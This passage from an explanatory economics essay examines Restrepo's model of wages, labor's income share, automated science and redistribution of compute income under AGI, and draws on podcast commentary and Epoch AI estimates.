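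Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails in this case, but he says AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which limits the damage. He adds in a footnote that even if it did not, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. In the example, this total rises from 100 to 150. He concludes that AGI cannot make people collectively worse off, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own no land, although everyone has their own labor to sell. A worker who rents a home would be paid less while landowners' incomes rose.

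It is uncertain how soon scarcity would hurt wages. Trammell notes that natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, and he considers constant returns a reasonable approximation while the economy stays close to present conditions. An economy with thousands of times more compute might be far from those conditions. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues from decreasing returns that wages will plausibly fall that far, though it adds that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

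Benzell raises another possibility, which doesn't depend on land being scarce. People are productive partly because someone invests in tools for them, and that money might go into autonomous machines instead. Trammell formalizes this in a model where returns to scale are constant and capital can either work alone or equip people. Suppose 100 workers use 100 units of equipment, produce the square root of labor times equipment, and earn 0.5 each. If machines that work alone become twice as productive, owners earn the most by leaving only 25 units with the workers, whose wage falls to 0.25. This effect is absent from Restrepo's model because its workers use no equipment that an owner could move elsewhere. Trammell also finds that wages rise if the technology that makes workers productive improves as fast as the autonomous machines do.

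Benzell and Fradkin nonetheless think the average real wage worldwide will probably be higher a century after AGI than it is today. Benzell puts the chance at 70% and Fradkin at 80%, although the show notes list Fradkin as agnostic. After discussing the paper, Benzell moves his estimate by only one percentage point, and he changes his mind about whether to move it up or down.

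## Growth, the labor share and who owns the compute

In Restrepo's basic model, wages stop rising once computers do part of every task, but output keeps growing. In the long run it grows at the same rate as compute, without any other technical progress (Proposition 3). The owners of compute receive the extra income, so their share of national income approaches one and labor's share approaches zero (Proposition 5).

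In the two-task economy, output is (Q + 500)/4 once there are at least 300 units of compute. The 200 workers together earn 125, however much compute is added.

| Compute | Output | Wages | Income from compute | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| 9,500 | 2,500 | 125 | 2,375 | 5% |
| 99,500 | 25,000 | 125 | 24,875 | 0.5% |

Output grows more slowly than compute at first, because the workers' contribution is fixed. Doubling compute from 500 units raises output by 50%, while doubling it from 9,500 units raises output by 95%.

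For the general case, Restrepo adds up the CEUs of all workers and calls the total "human compute". Labor's share of income cannot exceed

human compute / (Q + human compute)

In the example, labor's share equals this bound, 500/(Q + 500), because computers work alongside people in both tasks. The share is below the bound when people alone do some of the supplementary work, because they earn less than A × CEU.

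The example also illustrates the paper's title. With 9,500 units of compute, output falls by 2.5%, from 2,500 to 2,437.5, if half the workers in each task quit. Before AGI, the same loss of workers would have cut output by half, from 100 to 50.

The change is even clearer if only the workers in task 1 quit. Before AGI, output would fall to zero because the economy needs both tasks, and the workers in task 2 would lose all their income too. With 9,500 units of compute, output falls by 25, exactly what the workers who quit had been earning, and nobody else loses any income.

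### Human brains and installed compute

Restrepo uses his estimates of the brain's computing power to suggest how small labor's share could become. Here he lowers the bottom of the range for one brain from 10^16 to 10^15 operations per second, while the top is 10^18. Eight billion people would then have a combined computing power of about 10^25 to 10^28 operations per second. If total computing power reached the distant limit of 10^54, labor would receive about one part in 10^26 of all income, even using the higher figure.

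Present-day computers are nowhere near that limit, but they now far exceed the 10^21 in the paper. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100 processors were running at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that this unit compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 of them per second. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the annual rate Li estimated, it can now perform roughly 10^23 operations per second.

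Human compute would still be at least 80 times larger, so the bound on labor's share would be about 99% or higher and would have no practical effect yet. The next table shows how much compute would have to grow to lower that bound. The last two columns compare Li's rate with the 29% a year implied by Restrepo's figures for 1980–2007.

| Operations per second to replace one person | Bound on labor's share | Growth in compute needed | Years at 2.6-fold a year | Years at 29% a year |
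|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 50% | 80-fold | 5 | 17 |
| 10^15 | 1% | 8,000-fold | 9 | 35 |
| 10^18 | 50% | 80,000-fold | 12 | 44 |
| 10^18 | 1% | 8-million-fold | 17 | 62 |

These figures are not forecasts. AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, so compute could grow 8-million-fold only if it became vastly cheaper or the economy became vastly larger.

Brain estimates are also only a stand-in for CEUs. Software may need far more or far less compute than a brain uses for the same task, and physical work also takes energy and machinery. A tenfold error in the estimate moves the dates by about two and a half years at the faster rate and nine years at the slower one.

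In the most prominent press article about the paper, Lichtenberg wrote in *Fortune* that all human brains combined have a computing power of roughly 10^18 flops, but that is Restrepo's figure for a single brain. If it were the total for all brains, today's AI chips would already have about 100,000 times the computing power of humanity, and labor's share could be no more than about 0.001% once computers could do every task.

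### What a limit implies about the next hundred years

Benzell and Fradkin object on their podcast that a proof that labor's share goes to zero does not establish when it will become small. They prefer to ask what will have happened a century after AGI arrives. Benzell gives a probability above 90% that the share will have fallen from about 60% of income today to between 5% and 20%, and less than 10% that it will be below 1%. Fradkin also considers a share below 1% unlikely. Neither changed his mind after discussing the paper.

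The labor share's starting level depends on how it is measured. Employee pay and benefits, which exclude self-employment earnings, come to roughly half of US gross domestic income.

If brains are a fair guide to CEUs, the bound falls below 1% within a century, even at the slower growth rate in the table. But the bound applies only when computers can do every task. Restrepo assumes this will happen but doesn't say when. Benzell imagines computers taking over 90% of jobs, then 95%, then 97%, with the last essential job still earning a large share of income a hundred years later. In the model, a single bottleneck task that only people can do would be enough to produce this result, so the hundred-year forecast depends more on the task that is hardest to automate than on the average one.

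### When computers do the science

Everything so far assumes that technology stops improving once computers can do every task. Restrepo then adds scientific work, which produces no output directly but makes later production more efficient. Output becomes

Y = Z × F

where Z is the level of technology. Z grows at the rate Z^(−β) × G, where G is the amount of scientific work, combined from different research tasks in the same way that F combines production tasks. The positive number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As Z rises, the same amount of research yields a smaller percentage improvement.

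In older models of this kind, people do the research, so technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Restrepo assumes instead that computers can do all scientific tasks, that compute grows exponentially at a rate g_Q, and that a fixed fraction of it goes to science. He also assumes that all scientific and production work is a bottleneck. Computers then eventually do part of every task in both areas (Proposition 9).

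Technology can then grow steadily only if Z^β rises as fast as compute, so that the added compute exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Technology therefore grows at g_Q/β. Output grows with both technology and the compute used in production, at a rate of g_Q × (1 + 1/β) (Proposition 10). If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, technology grows by 5% and output by 15%. This growth can continue even if the population shrinks.

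Proposition 11 gives the best long-run division of compute between science and production. If people discount future well-being by 2% a year and gain equally from each doubling of consumption, about 29% of compute should go to science at the growth rates above. If scientific knowledge starts low relative to the available compute, science's share should be higher at first and then decline.

Automated science also changes what happens to wages, though Restrepo does not draw this out. His equation for output is

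Y = Z × A × (compute used in production + human compute in production)

so one more production worker adds Z × A × CEU to output. This is the earlier wage multiplied by Z, and it grows at g_Q/β. In the example, wages double about every 14 years and output about every five. Labor's share still goes to zero, because output grows faster than wages, but pay does not stagnate. Restrepo's warning that supplementary work won't offer rising wages therefore applies to the version with fixed technology.

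Whether pay rises depends on what the new discoveries improve. Z raises the output of people and computers in the same proportion, as a better crop variety might. Better algorithms instead reduce the compute that a worker saves. In the two-task economy, halving both computing requirements did not change wages.

### Saving, reinvestment and the risk of an explosion

Restrepo takes the growth rate of compute as given. Benzell calls it partly a social decision, because somebody has to save income and turn it into more compute. In the earlier example, a unit of compute earned 1 unit of output a year, took 2 units to build and required 0.4 units a year for replacement. Owners who reinvest the remaining 0.6 increase their compute by 30% a year. If they consume half of that 0.6, growth falls to 15%. Benzell therefore thinks anyone who cares about an automated future should care about the national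 saving rate.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that investment would continue forever. His *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* responds to an essay by Trammell and Patel rather than to Restrepo, but the argument bears on the same premise. Savers want a return of perhaps 3% a year, and AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. An investment must then earn 33% of its cost every year. If returns fall below that, capital stops growing and labor keeps some share of income.

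In Restrepo's model, the return on compute does not fall toward zero, because the value of an additional unit settles at A. A unit that earns 1 a year and costs 2 returns 50%, which exceeds Albrecht's threshold, while one that costs 5 returns 20%, which does not. The 33% may overstate the problem of obsolescence, because an old chip can still do the same computations when a better one appears. If chips lose value because new ones are cheaper, the same spending also buys more compute, and the return on a new chip rises as long as a unit of compute keeps earning A.

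Restrepo's conclusion that automated science need not cause a growth explosion is less secure once the model includes reinvestment. He is right that an explosion would require "an exploding amount of compute", but he rules that out by assuming that compute grows at a steady exponential rate. Suppose instead that owners reinvest everything left after replacing worn-out compute, and that building a unit of compute always costs 2 units of output. If science doubles the level of technology, each unit of compute earns 2 instead of 1, and growth in compute rises from 30% to 80% a year. The additional compute speeds up science, which raises growth again. The growth rate keeps rising without limit, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Shortages of land, energy or materials would limit growth before then, but the model doesn't include them.

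Benzell finds the steady growth in Restrepo's version reassuring because it makes an overnight leap in AI's power seem implausible. Fradkin doesn't, because steady exponential growth can be very fast. He gives the example of an automated AI factory that triples in size in a week.

### Who receives the income from compute

Restrepo mentions two ways to spread the income from compute. A government could redistribute it through a universal income, or society could treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share the returns. He does not develop either proposal, but the two-task economy gives an idea of the amounts. With 9,500 units of compute, a 10% tax on income from compute would raise 237.5, almost twice the total wage bill. Dividing it equally among the 200 workers would give each about 1.19, compared with the 0.25 that each worker in task 1 earns.

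Albrecht objects that a tax on capital eventually falls on workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest less when capital is taxed, and wages fall because workers have less capital to work with. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, since people can still choose to save less.

In Restrepo's long run, this mechanism stops working. If the tax reduced compute in the two-task economy from 9,500 units to 4,750, output would fall by almost half, but wages would stay at 0.25 and 1. Albrecht's warning applies more strongly to the transition, because additional compute raises total wages while compute is scarce. It also applies when computers do the science, because slower growth in compute means slower wage growth. Albrecht notes another economist's suggestion that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

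Public ownership would avoid a tax on private investors, but the public fund would have to keep investing. If it paid out all its income and never replaced old chips, its share of the world's compute would disappear.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies have many shareholders, so the income is less concentrated than the compute, but many people own no shares. Lichtenberg cites Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, as saying that 40% of Americans lack meaningful exposure to capital markets. Fink recommends expanding retirement investment, which would also bring business to companies like his.

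Where the compute is located also matters. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Most other governments have few data centers to tax or take into public ownership, so even a generous US scheme could leave most of the world's workers with only their wages.

Thompson and colleagues think society may need transfers to maintain people's welfare if the owners of AI gain the power to change how income is distributed. But those owners would have the motive and the means to block the transfers. A government might find it easier to establish a public claim on compute while wages are still a large part of national income and workers still have bargaining power.

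### Work and purpose

Other income can replace wages, but Restrepo thinks work has also given people a sense that their efforts improve society and that others would miss them. He argues that work no longer gives people this sense under AGI, because they know that living standards would hardly change if they stopped working. Unemployment isn't the cause, since everyone in his model can still find work at a positive wage.

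Restrepo's argument concerns total output, but people may care more about particular people. A patient can miss a nurse even if losing the nurse barely affects output. Restrepo expects that hospitality, live performance and other social work could continue to offer "familiar and meaningful work". Fradkin likewise sees supplementary work mainly as a source of meaning, and imagines people making art for each other while AI explores the universe and cures cancer.

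Thompson and colleagues add that people whose basic needs are met may want work for its own sake, because it lets them create or learn. Higher output could not make up for losing that work to full automation, unless AI also provided activities they found as fulfilling. Restrepo's model leaves out this loss because people in it value what work produces, not the experience of doing it.
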